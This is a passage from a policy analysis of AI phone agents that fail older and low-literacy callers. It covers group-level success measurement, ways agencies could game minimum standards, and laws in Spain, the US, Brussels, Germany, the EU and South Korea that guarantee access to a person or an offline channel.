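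Results from small groups are uncertain. If the agency follows up 50 people and finds that it served 43 of them (86%), the true share could plausibly be from about 76% to 96%. But large groups can hide differences between the people in them. In Seshadri and colleagues' shopping tests, speakers of Standard American English in the oldest age group did slightly better than those in the youngest (52% compared with 49%), while the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English did worse than the youngest (33% compared with 41%). The 33% is rough because it comes from only 22 people. Still, a minimum success rate for everyone over 55 could miss a problem like this.

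### Building an agent that notices its failures

When the agent offers a human matters as much as whether it offers one. If it made the offer at the start of every call and all 200 accepted, staff would serve 160 of them. Waiting until the machine has failed serves more only if at least nine in ten of the people it fails stay on the line. But an early offer would also attract some of the 800. If 80 of them took it, staff would have 280 cases instead of 180. A reasonable compromise is to offer a person at the first sign of trouble, such as a long silence or a repeated question.

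The agent could also record what each caller wanted in her own words, where the conversation ended, and whether she got what she needed. The last entry needs an "unknown" option, which the agency shouldn't count as a success. Politeness is poor evidence that a caller has understood. *DischargeBench*, for example, simulates a patient with low health literacy who hides confusion by agreeing. Asking the caller to say what she will do next is a better check, and finding out a month later whether her payment arrived is better still.

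Follow-up questions can help people explain a problem they can't name. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), 34 people aged 63 to 91 judged questions that an AI system wrote about technology problems. Most felt able to answer them, but those with better digital skills were somewhat more confident. A log built on such answers would therefore describe the needs of skilled users more fully, and its readers should allow for that.

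To have any effect, the agent's reports should go to a manager whose targets don't depend on keeping calls away from staff. They should give results for each group, the number of unknowns and the latest estimate of how many entitled people never called. The agent can't produce that estimate from its own conversations.

### How organisations could cheat

Managers can game a floor as they can game an average, most easily by shrinking the group. With the machine alone, the agency serves 60 of the 200. If it reclassifies 120 of the 140 failures as people who "no longer require assistance", it can report serving 60 of 80, exactly 75%.

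The agency could also favor the easiest cases within a group, such as people with low literacy whose children can fill in the form. If it counts claims made by helpers as successes for the automated service, it may meet the required minimum without serving anyone better. An outside body could make this harder by drawing its own sample from everyone entitled to claim and asking them what happened, including whether someone else did the work. The agency shouldn't know in advance whom the body will ask.

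### Measuring groups without labelling people

Many organisations already hold dates of birth, so reporting by age requires little new information. Literacy is much more sensitive. Few people would want to take a reading test before discussing their pension, and some would hang up, worsening the problem the agency was trying to measure. A reading score on file could also embarrass the claimant if staff mentioned it.

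An agency could learn whether poor readers receive less than the minimum standard of service without scoring every caller or identifying the poor readers. Independent researchers could test the reading of a few hundred volunteers from a random sample of people entitled to the service, compare the results with how the service treated them, and give the agency only the totals. The researchers would also have to report how many people refused, because volunteers may read better than those who refuse.

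To help a particular caller, the agent could ask whether she would like her letters read to her over the phone, and record only her answer. That note still reveals something about her, but much less than a reading score would, and she can have it removed.

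## Does a legal right to a person or an offline channel solve the problem?

An organisation can find out whom its service fails and still decide that helping them would cost too much. Some legislatures and courts have limited that choice, usually by requiring a company or public body to keep a person, a counter or a telephone line available. The table compares six rules as they stood at the start of December 2026.

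| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's customer-service law | Providers of basic services, and other large companies | A customer asks for a person | Consumer authorities, or financial supervisors for banks | In force, but companies have until 28 December to comply |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | US businesses with customer service | A customer asks for a person | Federal Trade Commission | A bill, not yet law |
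| Brussels ordinance on digital administration | Brussels public services | Nothing: the offline channels must always exist | Courts | In force since March 2024 |
| Frankfurt ruling on rail tickets | Deutsche Bahn | The seller demands contact details that the journey doesn't require | Courts and data-protection authorities | Decided in July 2025 |
| European Accessibility Act | Makers and sellers of certain products and services | Offering one of those products or services | National authorities | Applies since June 2025 |
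| South Korea's Digital Inclusion Act | Mainly public bodies, and businesses with kiosks | Making public policy, or running a kiosk | Mainly the science ministry | In force since January 2026 |

### Spain: a person within three minutes

Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) bars companies from relying on an answering machine or chatbot alone. Customers can ask for a person at any point in a call or chat, and the main menu must include that option. Companies may not cut callers off because they have waited too long. Disabled people and people aged 65 and over get priority on the telephone.

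The law applies to firms of any size that supply water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms or financial services. It also applies to other companies with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026), so there are no results yet.

Suppose an 80-year-old with only a landline gets an electricity bill for twice the usual amount. From 28 December she can ring the company for no more than the price of an ordinary call and ask for a person. If the operator doesn't help, she can ask for a supervisor, who must take over within three minutes or ring her back the same working day. The company has five days to reply to a billing complaint. If she withholds payment because of the dispute, it generally can't cut off her electricity before giving her a reasoned answer.

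Spanish consumer law already required companies to offer personal attention by telephone before the new law. That general right evidently didn't prevent the problems described in the new law's preamble, which says customers called repeatedly and reached untrained staff who contradicted one another. The new law adds deadlines and makes companies prove that they have complied.

The main deadline is ambiguous, though. Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "de media" (on average). This could mean that 95 of every 100 callers each wait less than three minutes, or that those 95 wait less than three minutes on average. On the second reading, a company could answer 80 of the 95 immediately, keep the other 15 waiting for 15 minutes and still comply, with an average wait of 2.4 minutes.

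For banks, financial-sector rules take precedence over the new law. Customers can't file a formal complaint with a bank by telephone, because they have to supply details of their contract. However, banks must consider customers' age and digital skills when choosing how customers can reach them. The law also covers central government, but apparently only when it sells something, so someone claiming a state pension would probably gain nothing.

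### The American bill

A bill before the US Congress would create a similar right. Businesses would have to tell customers at the start if they were dealing with AI, transfer them immediately to a person in the United States on request, and certify every year that they were complying (Office of Senator Gallego, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section*, 2025).

Two senators introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* on 29 July 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. If it becomes law, its customer-service duties would not start until a year after enactment, according to Financial Services Perspectives.

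The bill requires the person to be in the United States because it is also meant to protect American jobs. That requirement does little for a caller who wants her problem solved, and it could make the human option more expensive to provide. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports warnings from industry analysts that the bill could cause more problems than it solves.

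### Brussels: a counter, a telephone and a postal address

Customers in Spain have to ask for a person, whereas public services in Brussels must keep offline channels open even if nobody asks. The region's ordinance aims to put every administrative procedure online, but it also requires a physical counter, a telephone service and a postal option. People can use whichever they like throughout a procedure, according to be.brussels' *Le guide Bruxelles Numérique*.

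The first draft had no offline guarantee. According to Lire et Écrire, an adult-literacy organisation, Farida Tahar of the green party Ecolo credited hundreds of associations in the parliamentary debate with winning the guarantee. The organisation had pointed out that 42% of Belgians with little education had never dealt with a public authority online, compared with 34% of those aged 55 to 74. These groups overlap, but schooling seems to matter at least as much as age.

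Several non-profits and two trade unions still thought the final version had loopholes, and asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul parts of it. The text let authorities replace the three channels with alternatives and skip accessibility measures that were a disproportionate burden. The court dismissed the case in September 2025, but only after reading both exceptions narrowly, according to the Cour constitutionnelle's *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise* (2025). An alternative must itself be offline, such as a travelling advice session, and at least as good as what it replaces. An authority can't cite such a burden to drop the guarantee. Lire et Écrire welcomed this reading despite the dismissal.

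An 80-year-old applying for a regional grant can therefore post the form, ring to ask about the reply and take a missing document to the counter. Many offices presumably allowed this before, but she couldn't insist on it. If an office now sends her to its website, she can point to the ordinance and the ruling. The counter is especially useful to someone with low literacy, who can hand over a letter and ask what it means.

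The guarantee doesn't ensure that people who apply offline get an answer as quickly as those who apply online. The court required substitutes to be as good as the three offline channels, but doesn't appear to have required those channels to be as good as the website. An office that opened its counter only two mornings a week might comply. Lire et Écrire had also criticised the draft for not defining what people could do if an office shut them out, and a lawsuit is a slow way to get a form processed.

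### A cheaper train ticket in Germany

German rail passengers have no comparable guarantee, and their best-known court victory came through data-protection law. From October 2023, the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, refused to sell discounted Sparpreis tickets without an email address or mobile number, even at a station counter, according to heise online's *Backtracking on digital plans*. The tickets started at €21.99, according to Logan's *Deutsche Bahn receives criticism over Sparpreisticket model*. An 80-year-old with neither an email address nor a mobile number could still travel, but had to pay the standard fare. An old mobile phone would have been enough, so some people without a smartphone could still get the discount.

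She can now buy the cheaper ticket at the counter by giving her name, though this is due more to public criticism than to the court. Deutsche Bahn announced that it would drop the requirement at counters on 15 December 2024, according to *Deutsche Bahn lenkt bei Sparpreisen ein*, a statement from BAGSO, the federation of German senior citizens' organisations. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt didn't rule until July 2025. *Digitalzwang der Deutschen Bahn ausgebremst* (BigBrotherAwards, 2025) stresses that the company must keep selling the tickets without these details, so the ruling's main effect may be to stop it from bringing the requirement back.

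The court held that Deutsche Bahn couldn't demand contact details as a condition of sale, because the company didn't need them to carry the passenger. According to CIT (2026), an association of railway companies, Deutsche Bahn thought this too narrow, since a railway must also keep passengers informed about their journey. That objection is weak, because the court assumed that passengers could buy standard tickets without giving these details, so the company must have had some other way to inform them. Data-protection experts from other railways also complained that the court was interfering with companies' freedom to attach conditions to a special offer.

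The ruling concerns personal data, so it wouldn't stop Deutsche Bahn from closing the counter. It also didn't settle the wider dispute over digital-only services. When the company gave way on tickets, BAGSO complained that the company's discount card, the BahnCard, still required an email address and an online account. In June 2026 Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, was still campaigning for offline access to public transport, according to its lobbying entry, *Wahlfreiheit statt Digitalzwang im öffentlichen Verkehr* (2024).

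### Better machines instead of people

The European Accessibility Act covers ticket machines, payment terminals, consumer banking and online shops, among other things. Companies must design them so that disabled people can use them, for example by giving information through more than one sense. This also helps older people whose sight or hearing is failing. But the Act doesn't require a company to employ anybody or to have a help desk. If a company does have one, it must provide information about the accessibility features.

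The Act does less for people with low literacy. Banks must keep information about their services no harder than level B2 on the European scale for language learners, at which a reader can follow the main ideas of a complex text. That is probably well above what an adult at Level 1 in the OECD's survey can manage. Service firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt, and countries may let businesses keep old self-service machines for up to 20 years.

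South Korea's Digital Inclusion Act is broader but gives individuals less to rely on. It covers national plans, digital skills training, and assessments of how public policies affect people who struggle with technology. Outside its kiosk rules, its duties fall mostly on government, and someone stuck on a website can't demand a plan or an assessment. Practice can also lag far behind a clear duty. Six months after the kiosk duty in the related disability law reached most shops, the official map listed few accessible machines.

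### When the person can't help

A right to speak to a person would have changed little for Indiana's welfare claimants. They could already reach call-centre workers, but those workers often couldn't stop a refusal.

Spain's law deals with part of this problem. Customers can ask for a supervisor, get a reference number for their complaint and expect a reply that answers each of their points. Staff must also have suitable training. But companies don't have to give the operator or the supervisor the power to correct a bill, so a company could meet every deadline while its staff pass all the difficult cases to a department that customers can't phone.

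A right that depends on asking also doesn't help people who don't know they can ask. The callers who hang up at the invented bank's identity check could ask for a person before entering the code, but that person would probably ask for the same code. These callers would need another way to prove who they are, as well as a person to talk to.

Even an open counter can be hard to use if people have to book a visit online. Catalonia has removed that obstacle at its public offices by amending its law on administrative procedure. Under the amendment, published in December 2025 (BOE, 2025), appointments can never be compulsory, and offices may offer them only to improve in-person service.

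### What three minutes costs a small firm

A deadline for answering calls is harder for small firms to meet, because calls arrive at random and a small team has fewer people to handle a rush. The difference can be roughly estimated with the standard formula for call-centre queues, assuming that each call lasts six minutes on average, nobody hangs up, and a firm wants 95% of callers to wait less than three minutes.

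| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour | 10 | 1,000 |
| Staff needed if calls arrived one after another | 1 | 100 |
| Staff needed to meet the deadline | 3 | 105 |
| Paid staff time per call | 18 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The small firm pays for nearly three times as much staff time per call. Its employees could do other work between calls, which would reduce the effective cost. The Spanish law lets an outside company provide the service, so several firms could also share a call centre. But shared staff would know less about each firm's customers and might have less authority to help them.

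Most small firms in Spain fall outside the law unless they supply a basic service. Those that do can have their customer service audited every two years instead of annually if they justify it. Small non-profits that provide basic services don't have to comply until the government writes adapted rules for them. These exemptions are reasonable, but they make a customer's rights depend on the size of a company she may know little about.

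### People who never deal with the agent

Spain's law mainly protects customers, but it also counts people as customers if a company signed them up without consent or keeps billing them after they cancel. Someone who has never spoken to an AI sales agent could therefore use the law if the agent opened an account in her name by mistake.

European data-protection law goes further in one respect. If software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, she can usually give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene, even if she never used the software. A claimant could rely on this if an AI agent stopped her benefit, as long as she learned of the decision and realised she could challenge it.

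Neither right helps a patient who rings at nine and finds that other people's AI agents have booked every appointment. She can already reach a human receptionist, and nobody has made a decision about her that she could challenge. A Brussels-style guarantee would give her a telephone line and a counter but no appointment. Catalonia's rule helps more at public offices because it lets people turn up without booking, though this favours those who can travel and wait. To protect her, a law would have to change how the clinic shares out appointments, perhaps by requiring a lottery.

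### Contracts and published figures

Governments can also set conditions when they buy services. In the European Union, public bodies must apply the Accessibility Act's requirements when they buy the products and services it covers. A contract for an AI phone agent could go further and require a line staffed by people with authority to correct mistakes, and results reported separately for the groups most likely to struggle. If the supplier broke these terms, the buyer could withhold payment or end the contract without waiting for customers to learn their rights and complain.

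The conditions have to cover replacement by AI, however. The Office of Senator Gallego explains that under the American bill, federal agencies would prefer contractors that weren't on a public list of employers that had moved call-centre work abroad. A contractor that replaced its American call handlers with AI would apparently stay off the list, because no work would have gone overseas. For customer-service jobs lost to AI, the bill would require only a report from the labour department.

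A contract also protects people only if the buyer acts on the problems it finds. Indiana's contract with IBM included a target for abandoned calls, but the system ran for two years before the state ended the contract.

Outsiders can also apply pressure when companies publish their figures. Spanish companies outside finance must measure their service against the law's standards and publish an independent audit on their websites. Auditors must check that no measurement is wrong by more than 5%. One standard covers 95% of all calls received, so a caller who gives up after ten minutes counts as a failure under the stricter reading of the standard's phrase "on average". The US Social Security Administration's published average excludes such callers.

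Few older people who avoid the internet will read an audit on a company's website, but journalists and consumer groups can. But they will learn little from it about who got poor service, because the law doesn't require companies to report results by age.
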